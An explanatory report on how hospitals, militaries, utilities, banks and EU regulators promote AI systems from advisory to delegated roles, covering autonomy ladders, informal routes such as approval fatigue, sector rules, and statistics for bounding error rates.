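# How organizations promote AI systems from advisory to mission-critical roles

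## What it means to promote an AI system

Hospitals, armed forces, utilities, public agencies and companies often start by using an AI system as an adviser. The system gives a staff member a score, a ranking or a draft, and that person decides what to do. Later, the same system may prepare an order for someone to sign, or act by itself and log what it did. A *promotion* is any change that lets an AI system act with less human review than before, whether or not anyone formally decided it. A *demotion* returns the system to closer human review or narrower permissions. An organization that counts only formally approved changes will miss promotions caused by software settings, reviewer fatigue or staffing budgets.

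In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department sees 20 new patients an hour on a busy evening. A triage tool uses each patient's vital signs and complaint to assign an urgency category from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The category determines the patient's place in the queue, so a man having a heart attack could wait for hours if the tool puts him in category 4.

### A ladder with five levels

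*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the work of clinical AI into five levels, A0 to A4. The triage tool could operate at any of them.

| Level | Name | The triage tool at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the vital signs, with abnormal values in red |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Displays a suggested category; a nurse decides and types a category into the queue |
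| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the queue entry, which takes effect only when a nurse approves it for that patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Files patients in categories 4 and 5 by itself, within limits the hospital has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the queue through the shift, re-ranks patients as results arrive and adjusts which cases it handles alone |

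An *advisory system*, at level A0 or A1, informs or recommends while a person decides and acts. A system at A2 takes *human-confirmed action*, and one at A3 takes *delegated action*. The level is based on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorized that particular case. A fuller description also covers how strongly the output influences a decision, how far ahead in time the system works, and whether it can adapt its own scope.

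Two of the steps matter most. One of them, from A1 to A2, crosses what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, where the system begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute. Below that boundary, a nurse who has not looked at the suggestion still has to come up with a category. Above it, the entry is already complete, so the nurse can agree with one click but has to think and type to disagree. By Liu and Liu's definition, approval at A2 must be explicit, informed, specific to the case and given before the action takes effect.

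At the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, the tool starts to act without anyone approving what it does for the individual patient at the time. Someone may have approved the arrangement months earlier, and someone may read a summary the next morning. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, draws the same line, treating drafting hospital orders for a clinician to approve as a different level of agency from placing them. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places its critical transition at the move from advice to delegated execution.

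A level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, and a whole product rarely has just one level. The triage tool may file sprained ankles by itself but only advise on chest pain. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes such a split, in which the AI acts alone on some patient cases and supports clinicians on the rest, according to criteria fixed beforehand. A hospital can therefore promote a system for one group of patients without changing anything else.

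The five-level scheme is still a proposal. Liu and Liu apply it to documented and hypothetical systems, but leave it to independent evaluators to test whether different raters would put the same system at the same level. They also regard moving to a higher level as optional, since A1 or A2 may remain the right place for a system.

### Where such ladders came from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and most later scales of automation derive from their ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by splitting the work into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying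 it out. They wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and they thought the choice important because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The best-known scale to follow from this work is the scale of driving automation from SAE, the engineering society, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites as an example of a scale that regulation can be based on.

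The recent ladders concern AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Their levels have similar numbers but measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups the ladders by whether they grade how much of the work the agent can do alone, the agent's role towards the user, or the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role, with five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Approver" is fourth because that user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on something consequential. A nurse who approves every patient is much lower, at A2. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, has four levels, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*: the system only recommends, acts once a human approves,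 acts unless a human steps in, or acts with no human involvement.

A more useful new idea is to separate what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from ExxonMobil, gives each agent one rating for capability and another for permission. The capability rating sets the highest level of permission an agent can have, and reviewers then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. The company deliberately gave one data engineering agent in use there less permission than its high capability rating allowed. An organization can therefore promote a system without improving it technically, by giving the same software, with the same error rate, more authority.

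A promotion shows up on a ladder only if it crosses one of the ladder's boundaries. The third permission level in the ExxonMobil scheme covers agents whose actions need human approval and also agents that act without explicit approval as long as the company has some way to limit the harm. A system could therefore cross Liu and Liu's delegation boundary and keep the same ExxonMobil rating.

### Authority and criticality

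None of these levels measures how much an organization depends on a system. A system is *mission-critical* when its failure stops or seriously harms the organization's main work, whatever its formal authority. Suppose the triage tool stays at A1 for three years. By then, the department has thrown out its paper assessment forms, the newer nurses have only ever worked with a suggestion on the screen, and the queue software requires a suggestion to open a record. The tool still has no authority to act, but triage stops when its server fails. By contrast, the hospital's reminder system sends thousands of appointment reminders without anyone's approval, but a day without them causes only a few missed appointments.

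The harm a single wrong output can do is separate from how autonomous the system is. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* puts autonomy and impact on separate axes. It gives the example of two tools that have equal autonomy but differ in impact, one that writes internal administrative summaries and one that explains consent to trial participants. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone also depends on the action, not on who approved it. Four hours lost in a waiting room, for example, can't be recovered even if a nurse approved the action that caused the delay.

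Criticality matters to promotion because it can make a promotion impossible to reverse. To demote a system, an organization needs people who can do the work with less help from it. A hospital that has let those people go, or never trained them, may be unable to demote the system even if it wants to.

### Four routes to promotion

If the triage tool starts at A2, with a nurse approving each entry, it can reach A3, or something hard to distinguish from A3, in four ways.

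One way to promote an AI system is through formal approval. The hospital's safety committee compares six months of the tool's categories with the nurses' own, then authorizes the tool to file categories 4 and 5 without a nurse, for adults only, with a named physician responsible and a review date. The American Medical Association's framework of October 2026 is based on the same idea that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026). *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes an agent that works the same way in software. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill and cannot promote itself. Beyond the entry level, each promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, while a drop in quality triggers automatic demotion.

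A changed default setting can have the same effect without a committee. The nurses complain that patients wait for a click, so an analyst in the IT department changes one option, and entries now take effect after two minutes unless a nurse changes them. Nurses who used to approve each entry can now only veto it, which moves the tool across the delegation boundary, though the analyst may think of the change as a fix for a slow screen. Hospitals already have software with such options. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for clinical and operational leaders, mentions inbox tools that draft replies to patients and "in some configurations send" them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, predicts that once a system can patch a flaw in seconds, organizations will come to see human approval as a bottleneck and remove it.

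Even if nobody changes the settings, the nurses may stop checking. A nurse who spends 40 seconds on each patient before approving the entry in the first month may click after three seconds by the tenth, because the tool has been right so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, describes this as "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of the quick clicks will be sound, since a sprained ankle does not need 40 seconds, but in the log they look the same as clicks made without checking. The tool is still officially at A2, which requires informed approval. A click without a look is explicit and specific to the case, but it isn't informed, so for those patients the hospital is running a delegated system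 even though a nurse's name is on every entry.

The last way an organization can promote a system is through budget cuts that leave too few staff to check its output. With four triage nurses for 20 patients an hour, each nurse has 12 minutes per patient. Management notices that the queue moves faster since the tool arrived and cuts the team to two, which leaves six minutes. If a proper assessment takes eight, two nurses can assess 15 of the 20 patients and must accept the tool's category unchecked for the other five, even though the written procedure still requires a check of every patient. Lost expertise makes this worse over time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of organizations in which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. Replacing two experienced triage nurses may take months, much longer than the afternoon an administrator needs to restore a software setting.

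Anyone looking for promotions would have to check the committee's minutes, the software change log, how quickly nurses click to approve, and the payroll. One route to promotion can also lead to another. When there are fewer nurses, they approve more quickly, which makes the approval step look pointless, and a committee may end up approving an arrangement that has been running for a year.

### Terms for what goes wrong, and for measuring it

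*Automation bias* is a person's tendency, in an individual case, to follow a system's output or rely on its lack of an alert instead of checking for themselves. For example, a nurse may see that a patient is grey and sweating but still assign him to category 4 because that is the category on the screen. A nurse may also fail to look for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because the tool raised no alarm.

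*Normalization of deviance* is the process by which a group's departures from a safety rule come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The hospital's rule is that a second nurse re-checks every infant the tool rates as low urgency. On busy nights the staff skip the re-check and no infant comes to harm. By spring, new staff learn that the rule applies only on quiet shifts.

*Automation creep* is the expansion of what a system does without review, through many small steps that nobody treats as a promotion. It can happen even when everyone follows the rules. The triage tool gains permission to file category 5 cases, then category 4, then to order X-rays of ankles and later of wrists, each time under a routine change ticket.

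A *premature promotion* is one made before the available evidence supports it, as when the committee moves the tool to A3 based on two quiet weeks in August. Whether an accident follows does not determine whether the promotion was premature.

The *correction rate* is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, and the *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that they detect. Suppose the tool assigns 1,000 categories, of which 50 are wrong, and the nurses change 20 entries, of which 15 were wrong and five were right. The correction rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the catch rate is 15 in 50, or 30%. The hospital can calculate the correction rate from its logs, but to calculate the catch rate it has to know which categories were wrong. The correction rate would also be 2% if the tool had made only 20 errors and the nurses had caught every one.

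A *silent trial* can supply some of the missing knowledge. The hospital runs the tool on live cases, hides its outputs from the staff handling those cases, and later compares the outputs with what happened to the patients. The results can go into a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feng and colleagues list its parts as the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A promotion changes the scope. A safety case for the triage tool at A2 depends on a nurse catching some of the errors, so the hospital cannot reuse it at A3, where there is no nurse for many patients.

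## What the written rules require

A hospital that moves its triage tool from A2 to A3 needs a new safety case, but no general law on promoting AI systems requires it to write one. Each sector instead has rules on a related subject: medical devices, weapons, nuclear plants, power grids or bank models. These rules can be compared by what triggers a review, who signs off, what evidence the organization must produce, what happens when the system changes, and whether anything forces a demotion.

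Most of the rules set clear requirements for putting a system into use, and some set them for when an engineer modifies it. They give much less guidance for cases where the system stays the same but people stop checking it.

### Hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions from that category. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law-firm briefing, lists the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and its purpose must be to support or advise a health professional. The fourth condition matters most for promotion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let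 the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" rather than rely mainly on them.

A tool at A3 cannot meet that condition, because it files some patients without any professional review. Formally promoting a tool from advice to delegated action can therefore turn exempt software into a regulated device. An emergency triage tool may be a device even when it only advises. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the factors that can bring software under FDA oversight.

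In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of the four conditions with a looser one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A clinician using such software has no alternatives to compare, so the exemption now depends more on the clinician's own checking. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for the FDA to make changes of this size without public comment. They also noted that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

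If the triage tool is a device, its manufacturer applies to the FDA, and the FDA decides. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA does not regulate how clinicians use a lawfully sold device on their own patients, so the hospital committee that authorizes A3 follows hospital policy and does not have to file anything with the federal government. State law can still restrict how AI is used. Utah, for example, had to waive part of its prescribing law for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

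A manufacturer must apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to authorize changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the modifications the manufacturer expects to make, the protocol for testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker of the triage tool might plan to retrain it every quarter on recent patients, and to release the new version only if it misses no more heart attacks than the old one on a fixed set of test cases. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, those retrainings need no new application. But under FDA guidance, the planned changes should stay within the device's intended use, so the plan is a poor fit for a promotion from A2 to A3, which changes how the software is used even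 if the software stays the same.

Device law has no rule that returns a tool to closer review when nurses miss too many of its errors. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have helped cause, and the FDA can order a recall of a dangerous product. By then patients have been harmed, and neither measure covers exempt software.

### Who is liable when a tool acts

In the United States, state tort law mostly determines who pays when a medical tool harms someone, but it has few settled rules for software that acts alone.

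As long as a nurse or physician makes the decision, malpractice law compares that person's conduct with what a reasonable professional would have done. Following the software's recommendation does not excuse a bad decision. At A2, the nurse who approved the wrong category is exposed to liability, usually together with the hospital as employer. At A3, no individual made a decision about the patient, so the patient's lawyer would have to argue that the hospital was negligent in choosing, configuring or supervising the tool, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product.

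The claim against the manufacturer also faces obstacles. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), FDA approval has blocked many state-law claims over devices that passed the agency's most demanding review. Most devices go through a less demanding review, which gives manufacturers much less protection. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

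A formal promotion shifts responsibility from the nurse towards the hospital and the vendor. If the tool stays at A2 on paper while nurses click without looking, a nurse's name remains on every entry. A hospital worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to keep the tool at A2, although it gains less by doing so if it is liable for its employees' mistakes anyway.

### Armed forces

The clearest promotion rule in these sectors is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This distinction is close to Liu and Liu's delegation boundary. An autonomous weapon generally needs a senior review, even if it is a modified version of an existing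 non-autonomous weapon.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fielding the weapon requires a separate approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

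Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. They include ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and similar defences for bases and vehicles, provided that they fire at objects and not at people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.

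The evidence must come from verifying the hardware and software and from realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and be robust against failure. The directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" numerically, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

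The rules on change are stronger than those for hospitals. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The armed services must also monitor for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing.

The directive's rule for demotion applies to each engagement separately. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must end it or get more input from the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off. But the directive does not specify a failure rate or type of incident that would cause a weapon to lose its approval.

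All these weapons, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule does not require a human decision about every target. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The requirement also applies mainly to design, so a well-built approval screen could satisfy it even if exhausted operators later click through every prompt.

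The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a person can therefore fall outside it, even if that person always fires where the software suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

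The directive is due for revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and criticized the routine confusion of the existing categories. The rules described above come from the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists as the latest.

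The same memorandum reduces the influence of outsiders. It places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with an external regulator, and directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that contracts must keep vendors from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system. A supplier that believes its system is not ready for its role would then have little power to withdraw it, and the military itself would have to decide to move it to a less critical role.

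### Utilities

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, set out "notional" levels of AI and autonomy in its 2023 AI strategic plan. Level 0 has no AI. At level 1, AI helps with guidance or office work that cannot affect the plant's safety or control. At level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3, algorithms decide and act under human oversight, and at level 4 they do so without it. Unlike Liu and Liu's ladder, the NRC's scale separates levels 1 and 2 by what the advice could affect. The NRC drew up the levels to plan its own work, and they do not bind plant owners.

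Older nuclear regulations can restrict how a plant uses AI. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the NRC's regulation on plant changes, a plant's owner must evaluate changes to equipment or procedures described in the plant's official safety analysis. The owner can usually make the change without NRC approval if it keeps a written evaluation on file. But the NRC must first amend the plant's licence if the change would, for example, increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or alter the plant's technical specifications. A separate regulation allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. Both regulations would restrict a plan to let AI move the control rods.

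Nuclear plants also have the firmest equivalent of a forced demotion. Their technical specifications list conditions for running the reactor, such as how many emergency pumps must work. If a plant fails to meet one, its operators must follow set remedial steps or shut the reactor down. The same format would suit an AI system. For example, a rule could require staff to return to manual work within a day if the system's error rate passes a limit. The current conditions cover things like pumps and valves, and would not normally cover software that sorts maintenance reports.

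The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the electricity grid. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is only advisory. The binding standards require utilities to staff key control-room positions with certified operators, and to authorize and document software changes on important control computers. They do not classify AI systems by autonomy. A utility must record that it installed a new version of a forecasting tool, but not that its operators have gradually stopped questioning the forecasts.

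In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published voluntary joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. The agencies advise owners to keep people in the loop, to design systems that fail safely, and not to leave safety decisions to large language models. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills a utility would need if it demoted the AI.

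### Banks

In 2011, US banks came under SR 11-7, supervisory guidance on the mathematical models they use to score loans or estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new guidance is less demanding and drops the annual review, the named "model owner" and the explicit duties of the board, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.

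The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to that letter, describes good practice rather than requirements. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Validation includes comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. If a bank extends a model beyond its original application, it should consider further analysis and review its controls. If performance deteriorates, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, but the guidance does not list returning decisions to human staff among these remedies.

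A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and its definition of a model leaves out deterministic, rule-based software. It therefore covers a statistical credit score, but not an AI agent that reads the score and pays out the loan.

For the models it covers, the guidance could help banks detect automation creep. Banks rate a model partly by its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. If loan officers who once glanced at a score now follow it every time, the model's exposure has risen even though its code hasn't changed. The guidance suggests that banks watch for conditions in which a model they consider immaterial may become material. A bank that applied this to its officers' habits would notice if fatigue had led them to rely more heavily on a model, but nothing requires banks to do so.

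The OCC issued a framework on AI agents for its bank examiners on November 4, 2026. OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for AI of all kinds, following an executive order. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

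According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, with approvals at important stages. It may also document the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. The framework distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring by someone with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. An employee who watches thousands of payments an hour and has no time to stop one would not count as actively monitoring them. But the framework is for examiners and creates no requirements for banks.

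State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published similar material for examiners: questions, documents and risk tiers. The April guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Few US banks are that large, so for many of them an examiner's questions may matter more than the guidance.

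### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies uses in several sectors as high-risk, including credit scoring, emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. It does not apply to military systems.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, context and level of autonomy. Article 14 therefore does not prohibit delegating actions to a system, and for most systems a person who monitors and can intervene may be enough. The requirements are stricter for systems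 that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

The provider signs a declaration of conformity after an assessment, which it conducts itself for most of the listed uses. The supporting technical file includes test results, risk management and the oversight measures. A *substantial modification*, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. An organization that modifies someone else's system in this way takes on the provider's duties. The hospital might have become a provider when the analyst made the triage tool's entries take effect after two minutes, if the maker had designed the tool for case-by-case approval.

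Organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Among the rules for hospitals and banks, this suspension duty is the closest to a forced demotion, although it stops the system instead of returning it to an advisory role.

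None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duties for the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the wish to have technical standards ready first. The Act also mostly exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, eventually have to comply. A private hospital could install a triage tool in 2027 and later let its review lapse without bringing the tool under Article 14.

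### The five answers side by side

| Rules | What triggers a review | Who signs | Evidence | When the system changes | Forced demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Sale of software that counts as a device | The FDA, on the manufacturer's application | Often equivalence to an existing device | New application for significant changes, unless an authorized plan covers them | Recall of a dangerous product |
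| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon, unless exempt | Three senior officials, before development and before fielding | Realistic testing; "sufficient confidence" | New review if the weapon falls outside the earlier approval | Only within a single engagement |
| NRC regulations | A change to equipment or procedures in the safety analysis | The plant's owner, or the NRC for larger changes | Written safety evaluation | Same process | Remedial steps or shutdown if the plant misses a safety condition |
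| NERC standards | Software changes on important control computers | The utility | Record of the change and security checks | Same process | None specific to AI |
| Federal bank guidance, April 2026 | First use of a model; new uses | No named role | Validation; comparison with outcomes | Further analysis, as good practice | None |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Deployment or material change | Whoever the bank chooses | Testing in proportion to the consequences | Reassessment, as an option | Suspension, as an option |
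| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Sale or use of a high-risk system | The provider | Technical file and conformity assessment | New assessment after a substantial modification | Suspension if the system presents a risk |

### When review fades and the software stays the same

Suppose the people who approve an AI system's proposals in every sector used to take 40 seconds on each one and now take three. The system's code, approval button and written procedure have not changed.

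The FDA looks at a medical device's intended use, which depends mainly on the manufacturer's claims and design. Under the agency's regulations, an authorized device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its manufacturer knows that clinicians use it differently. A vendor would therefore not have to submit a new application solely because its logs record many three-second approvals.

A weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets, however briefly the operator looks at them. Commanders and operators have a general duty to use weapons with appropriate care. A careless approval could breach that duty, but it would not trigger a senior review.

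At a nuclear plant, an engineer who signs off on an AI system's output without reading it may be violating a procedure, and an NRC inspector who found out could cite the owner. But the regulation on plant changes doesn't apply, because neither the equipment nor the procedures have changed. The EU's requirement to support the people who oversee a system will address the problem more directly once it takes effect, but an authority would still have to learn that the overseers had stopped checking the system's output.

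The rules cover changes to settings better. Under the Pentagon's directive, a new mode in which a weapon selects its own targets makes the weapon autonomous, no matter who turns the mode on. Coverage is less certain on the power grid, where the standard for control computers concentrates on items such as software versions, open network ports and security patches. A utility could turn off an approval prompt in its existing software without changing any of these.

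Few rules deal with staffing cuts. The NRC sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, and California sets nurse-to-patient ratios. Both requirements keep people on site, but neither reserves any of their time for checking an AI system's output. No rule in the table requires an organization to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch once a system is in use, so an approval step that has stopped catching errors can remain fully compliant.

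## How much evidence "reliable enough" takes

To decide whether the triage tool can file patients without a nurse, the hospital needs to know how often the tool would be wrong if nobody corrected it. The hospital will probably start with a run of cases in which the tool made no mistakes. It can use basic statistics to calculate an upper limit on the error rate from that run, though the limit is often higher than people expect.

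### The rule of three

Suppose the tool has the same unknown probability, p, of giving any patient the wrong category, and one patient's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets one patient right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets n patients right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

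(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. They credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients.

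| Cases | Time at 20 patients an hour | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 hours | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 150 hours | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 hours | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% |

After 250 cases without an error, the tool could still assign the wrong category to 1.2% of patients, or about one every four hours at 20 patients an hour. A tool with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in 20, but that does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.2%. Utah's prescription pilot uses 250 cases as one of its thresholds, along with 1,000.

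Published limits differ because some statisticians use a stricter convention. In *Detecting a single event*, Bland sets the limit at the event rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing no events, which is 1.5% for 250 cases and 0.37% for 1,000.

### What one error changes

If the tool makes one error, the hospital has to calculate the chance of seeing no more than one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

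With one error in n cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.74/n. One error in 250 cases therefore raises the limit to 1.9%, from 1.2% with no errors. To get back to 1.2%, the hospital would need almost 400 cases in total with no second error.

The 5% calculation holds only if the hospital sets the number of cases beforehand and counts every error. If it restarts the count after each error without fixing the tool, and waits for 250 correct cases in a row, any tool that is sometimes right will eventually pass. A tool with a 1.2% error rate would take about 1,600 patients on average, or 80 hours at 20 patients an hour.

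Treating zero observed errors as an error rate of zero is also risky. *The First Positive* gives the example of a test for a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the disease, but if it gives one false alarm per 13,000 people, only 4.9% do. Testing several thousand people without a false alarm would not be enough to tell these two tests apart.

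### Failures too rare to test for

When failures are rare enough, no affordable test is long enough to show how often they happen. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organization, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

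Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles, or about a month of driving, would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than people do. Similarly, a hospital may be able to measure within weeks how often its tool picks the wrong category, but not how often the tool causes a death.

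Requirements in aviation can be stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Fixing each bug and testing again does not solve the problem, because the common bugs appear first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. For one program from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take 340,000 years to appear.

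Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. By their calculation, the program has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. For a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without failing, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure.

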